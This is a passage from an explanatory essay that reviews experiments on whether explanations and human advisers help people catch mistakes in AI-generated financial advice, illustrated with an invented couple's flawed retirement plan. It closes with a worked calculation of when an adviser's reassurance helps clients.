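|---|---|---|
| List of available data | Belton and colleagues | Best overall of four explanations |
| Importance of each feature, in words | Belton and colleagues | Slightly better for wrong data, worse for faulty logic |
| Formula or decision rule | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues; Belton and colleagues | Usually worse |
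| The AI's main reasons, with rich data | Lu and Zhang; Wang and colleagues | Better loan decisions |
| Written reasons from a language model | The study of 228 evaluators | More persuasive, no more accurate |
| Record of an agent's actions | Microsoft Research | Faster checking, similar accuracy |
| Model documentation | None of these studies | Unknown |
| Counterfactuals | None of these studies | Unknown |

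The table does not include Shapley attributions, although many firms use them. Chan offered some participants explanations based on them, and Spillner and colleagues showed them to some participants, but the main results concern whether people wanted or read the explanations. Neither study shows whether a professional who sees "age, −13 points" finds more mistakes.

The gap for counterfactuals is awkward for European law, because the Court of Justice suggested that counterfactuals might satisfy the right to an explanation. Counterfactuals could also make a program look more reliable than it is. For instance, the couple's 95% chance of success if they spend $65,000 a year leaves out inflation, as does the 86%.

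None of these studies gave investment advisers a client's plan to check, but an advisory firm could run such a test. It would plant errors in old plans, randomly assign its advisers different explanations, and count how many errors they found. Belton and colleagues needed about 2,200 people per group to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. The firm would need about 90 independent reviews per group to detect a difference as large as the one between 51% and 31%, the highest and lowest detection rates for the ignored income.

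## What disclosure and a human adviser do for the client

The client can still stop a mistake that the adviser misses, because nobody acts on the plan until the client accepts it. A named adviser and a full explanation might help the client spot the mistake, or they might be so reassuring that the client doesn't look. Most experiments with clients measure only how closely people follow advice, so they can't distinguish between these two effects. A few also show whether people benefited from following the advice.

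### A field experiment at a German savings bank

In 2021, one of Germany's largest savings banks was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, used the opportunity to test how customers respond to advice from an AI and from a banker who works with one.

To produce the advice, they first trained a statistical model on about a million past loans to predict default from seven facts, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. Then 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans using the same seven facts. The bankers first judged each loan on their own, then saw the model's risk estimate and made a final recommendation. They were paid for correct recommendations.

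The bankers changed the advice but didn't improve it. In 70% of cases, they ended up agreeing with the model about whether to invest. Their recommendations were on average three percentage points less accurate than the model's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Customers received advice on ten of the loans, based on the bankers' most common final answer for each. The bankers and the model disagreed on only two of these investment decisions. The bankers rightly recommended a €30,000 renovation loan that the model had rejected, and wrongly rejected a €5,000 one that it had recommended. The bankers and the model were therefore each right about seven of the ten loans.

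The bankers made their own assessments first, which may have partly protected them from the model's mistakes. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations of criminal cases in which incorrect AI support affected people's judgement of the defendants.

In the second stage, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches. For each loan, customers could invest €100 or keep the money. They decided once on their own and again after seeing the advice. Some customers, drawn by lottery, were paid according to one of their decisions. Each customer read one of three descriptions of the adviser.

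| Adviser described | What customers read | Real source of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The AI learned from more than 800,000 pieces of data and identified 70% of defaulters in a test | The model |
| Banker using AI | The same facts about the AI; the banker always makes the final decision and has no financial reason to mislead | Bankers and the model |
| Banker | The banker used experience and has no financial reason to mislead | Bankers and the model |

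On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 79% of the time when it came from a banker using AI and 68% when it came from AI alone. After adjusting for other differences, Yang and colleagues estimated that the banker raised this rate by 15.5 percentage points. The effect was about 21 points for riskier loans and statistically unclear for safer ones. Hiding the AI's role made no clear difference, so customers seem to have responded to the banker rather than to the combination of banker and AI.

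The statement that the banker had no reason to mislead participants could alone have persuaded them, so Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment with more similar descriptions. Both groups received the same advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time. The 87 participants analyzed still followed the advice about 7 points more when a banker was involved.

The effect was linked to what the researchers call emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people felt relying on the adviser, and was concentrated among those who were unsure of their own decisions. The researchers measured emotional trust but didn't vary it, so this explanation is less certain than the effect itself. Participants' beliefs about accuracy didn't explain the effect. On average, they expected a banker working alone to be right less than 70% of the time.

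### Where the 45% gain comes from

Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' payoffs after advice were about 45% higher with the banker than with AI alone, even though the banker hadn't made the advice more accurate. This looks like a strong argument for human advisers.

However, the estimate depends almost entirely on four loans. The statistical method gives every combination of loan and advice its own baseline, so it can't separate the effect of the banker from the effect of different advice on the six loans where the groups saw different risk ratings or recommendations. The published list of loans shows that the advice on the remaining four was correct. Two were sound loans worth funding, and two were worth avoiding because the borrowers later defaulted.

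The gain therefore shows that people do better when they follow correct advice more often. It provides almost no evidence about customers who trusted a banker's wrong recommendation, such as advice to fund a €12,000 loan that defaulted.

The 45% also comes from the logarithm of the payoff, which gives total losses great weight. If a default wipes out the whole €100, avoiding eight defaults in every 100 decisions is enough to produce the 45%, even though it raises the average payoff by only about €8. That gain is worthwhile, but the percentage makes it sound much larger. Yang and colleagues warn against applying the result where the AI is unreliable, because a human's involvement could then encourage over-reliance.

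### Letting people change the recommendation

Clients may also accept automated advice more readily if they can adjust it themselves. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American teenagers had done in a national maths test. Participants chose between an algorithm's recommendation and another person's, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit their chosen recommendation unchanged, and the other could alter it.

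People who had to submit the algorithm's recommendation unchanged chose the algorithm 66% of the time, compared with 73% for those who could change it. The second group's predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points instead of 17.4. They changed 63% of the recommendations, but they were a little less likely to change the ones with the largest errors and changed those by less. They also felt more confident in their predictions.

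The loss of accuracy is small, and the task gave people little chance to do better, because they had the same nine facts about each student as the algorithm. When a recommendation was badly wrong, the student had often done unusually well or badly for their profile, which nobody could have predicted from it. The invented couple, by contrast, know things their planning agent doesn't. They could probably improve the plan by correcting its figure for their spending, but they could easily make it worse by raising the expected return on shares.

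### Telling good advice from bad

The experiment in the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* deliberately gave some people bad advice, which neither of these studies did. In it, 7,771 Canadian adults divided an imaginary $20,000 among shares, bonds and cash. Most first received a sound or unsound suggestion from a human called Alex, from Alex using an AI tool, or from an AI called Kai. In the second round, for example, the unsound suggestion for a cautious investor was to put 75% in shares, while the sound one was 20%.

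People followed Alex with AI most closely. Their allocations deviated from the suggestion 9% less than those of people advised by Alex alone, and 6% less than those of people advised by Kai. These differences could be due to chance. The full report, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), gives a p-value of 0.037 for the larger difference, which is above the stricter threshold of 0.0125 the researchers used because they made four comparisons. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the German result.

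People's allocations deviated 74% less from the sound suggestions than from the unsound ones. Some of that may be good judgement, but the sound suggestions may also have been closer to what people already wanted. The first round of the experiment supports the second explanation. In that round, the unsound suggestion put 20% in cash, which was far too much by the researchers' standard but about what people tended to choose for themselves, and people followed it more closely than the sound one.

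The Ontario Securities Commission also concludes that unsound suggestions from every source materially affected people's choices. The couple may be especially susceptible because they were hoping for a plan that lets them retire next year.

### How much detail to give

Detailed disclosure can make people less willing to take advice, but this doesn't necessarily protect them. *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) reports five experiments in which people followed an algorithm's advice more than identical advice from a human. A summary of the algorithm's prediction errors didn't weaken that preference, but a more elaborate presentation of its performance did. The researchers think the extra mental effort probably made people less likely to take the advice. If so, the detail would put people off good advice as well as bad.

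Longer explanations of how a recommendation came about seem to reassure people. Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024), in *Why should I trust you?*, tested this on invented websites that claimed to use AI. In the first experiment, 249 people received a wellness plan with an explanation of 55 or 120 words. In the second, 235 people received a car insurance recommendation with an explanation of 53 or 398 words. The researchers expected the longer versions to cause overload, but people who received them said they understood the system slightly better and felt more assured.

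People rated their own understanding, and the websites only pretended to analyse their data, so people felt they understood an analysis that had never taken place. The belief that the system was competent was also more closely linked to assurance than to understanding. Similarly, in the FCA's credit card trial, people who saw more of the workings felt more able to challenge a wrong decision but missed more faulty logic.

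In the car insurance experiment, the long explanation raised people's sense of understanding when it appeared automatically, but its length made almost no difference when people had to click a button to read it.

Ioannou, Tavalaei and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explainability In AI-Driven Financial Decision Making*, compared a human adviser with AI advisers that gave clearer or less clear explanations. How much trust and information quality affected people's willingness to follow financial advice depended on the adviser, the clarity of the explanation and the risk of the decision. Findings about car insurance advice may therefore not apply to retirement planning.

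### Four benefits a client might get

Disclosure could help the couple understand their plan, give them a good reason to trust it, let them contest it, or give them evidence for a later complaint. It can do one of these without the others. For example, the couple could reasonably trust an agent with an excellent test record without understanding it, or understand a plan perfectly but have no way to make the firm correct it.

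| Benefit | What would show that clients have it | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | They can predict how the plan would change if prices or their spending rose | Mostly how well people thought they understood, as in Nizette and colleagues |
| Justified trust | They accept good plans and reject bad ones | How closely people followed advice; the Ontario Securities Commission also varied its quality |
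| Ability to contest | They find a mistake and get the firm to correct it | The FCA trial measured whether people challenged wrong credit decisions, but no firm had to respond |
| Evidence for a complaint | An ombudsman can establish from their documents what went wrong | Nothing |

Even a real understanding of the model may not help a client catch its mistakes. In the apartment-pricing experiments, the people who understood the model best were no better at this than the others.

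Researchers have studied trust more than any other benefit, but usually without checking whether people had good reason for it. A firm that used these studies to design its disclosures would learn a lot about getting clients to accept recommendations but very little about helping clients reject them.

### What the couple could challenge

Suppose the firm gives the invented couple everything it has before they leave their jobs. This includes the 5,400 transactions and how the agent classified each one, the agent's log, the program's code and assumptions, and all 36 million simulated values.

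The client could successfully challenge the $80,000 spending figure. They know they moved $45,000 between their own accounts, and if they sorted the payments by size, the transfer would be near the top of the list. The two account statements prove the mistake, so the firm would have little basis for disputing it.

Correcting only that mistake could leave the couple worse off. The reported chance of success would rise from 86% to 95%, even though the program still ignored inflation. Their check would have made them more confident in a plan that could still fail.

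They could also challenge the missing inflation adjustment if they noticed it. Anyone who remembers what groceries cost thirty years ago can see the problem with a fixed withdrawal. But a full technical disclosure might show the fixed withdrawal only as a line of code that neither of them can read. They would be more likely to notice it in a one-page summary that stated it in words.

The assumed investment returns are harder to dispute. If the program assumes that shares will return 7% a year, the couple can see the number but can't prove it is too high, because nobody knows what shares will return over the next thirty years. They could ask the firm to run the plan again at 5% and see whether the money still lasts, though they might need a second adviser to suggest it.

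The simulated values would be almost useless to them, because checking those would show only that the program had counted correctly.

A technical disclosure might also contain nothing about suitability. If the couple object to a one-in-seven chance of running out of money, their best argument is that the husband told the adviser he had sold all his shares in the last crash, but that helps them only if the adviser wrote it down. They could also point out that the plan leaves out their daughter's deposit, but the firm would hardly be to blame if they had never mentioned it.

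The couple can always decline the plan, which puts them in a stronger position than someone whose loan application a bank has refused. But declining doesn't give them a correct plan, and they have to object before they retire.

### If the money runs out

Suppose the couple accept the plan and their money runs out after 22 years. This alone wouldn't prove the advice was bad, because the plan had a one-in-seven chance of running out. To show that the firm made a mistake, they would need a dated copy of the plan that states the fixed withdrawals, and a record of what the adviser told them about inflation. It would also help to know which version of the program the firm used and what anyone had checked.

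The firm will probably have replaced its planning agent many times by then, so nobody could recreate the plan with the newer software. A short file that the couple saved on the day of the advice might be more useful to them than a huge one in a format they can no longer open.

Disclosure could also help the firm. The firm might argue that the couple accepted the fixed withdrawals, since page 212 of the documents mentioned them. The success of that argument would depend on the law and on how clearly the firm had explained the withdrawals, but a disclosure that nobody can use before the decision could still shift some of the blame to the client afterwards.

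The misrecorded transfer made the couple's retirement look more expensive than it was. On its own, the error might have led them to work an extra year or take fewer holidays. They would probably never have complained, because they wouldn't have known they could afford to do otherwise.

### When greater acceptance helps clients

Supporters of human involvement can fairly reply that people also lose money by ignoring good advice. On the four loans in the German comparison, where the advice was all correct, customers went against it less often when a banker was involved. If a familiar adviser persuades a nervous couple to follow a sound plan, the reassurance has helped them, even if the adviser didn't change the plan.

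The reply depends on how often the advice is good and on what a bad plan costs. For each extra client whom the adviser persuades:

average benefit = (share of good plans × gain from a good plan) − (share of bad plans × loss from a bad plan)

Suppose following a good plan leaves a client $10,000 better off than ignoring it, and following a bad one leaves them $100,000 worse off. Persuasion then helps clients on average only if more than about 91% of the plans are good. This assumes the adviser is equally persuasive about good and bad plans, which seems likely if clients respond to the adviser's presence and not to the plan's content.

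The result therefore depends on whether the adviser's review works. Suppose that 85% of an agent's drafts are good. At a firm whose advisers find and correct 60% of the bad ones, 94% of the plans that reach clients are good, and each extra client who accepts gains $3,400 on average. At a firm whose advisers correct only 20%, 88% of the plans are good, and each extra client who accepts loses $3,200 on average. Clients cannot tell which firm they are dealing with, because at both they meet a reassuring professional who has approved the plan.
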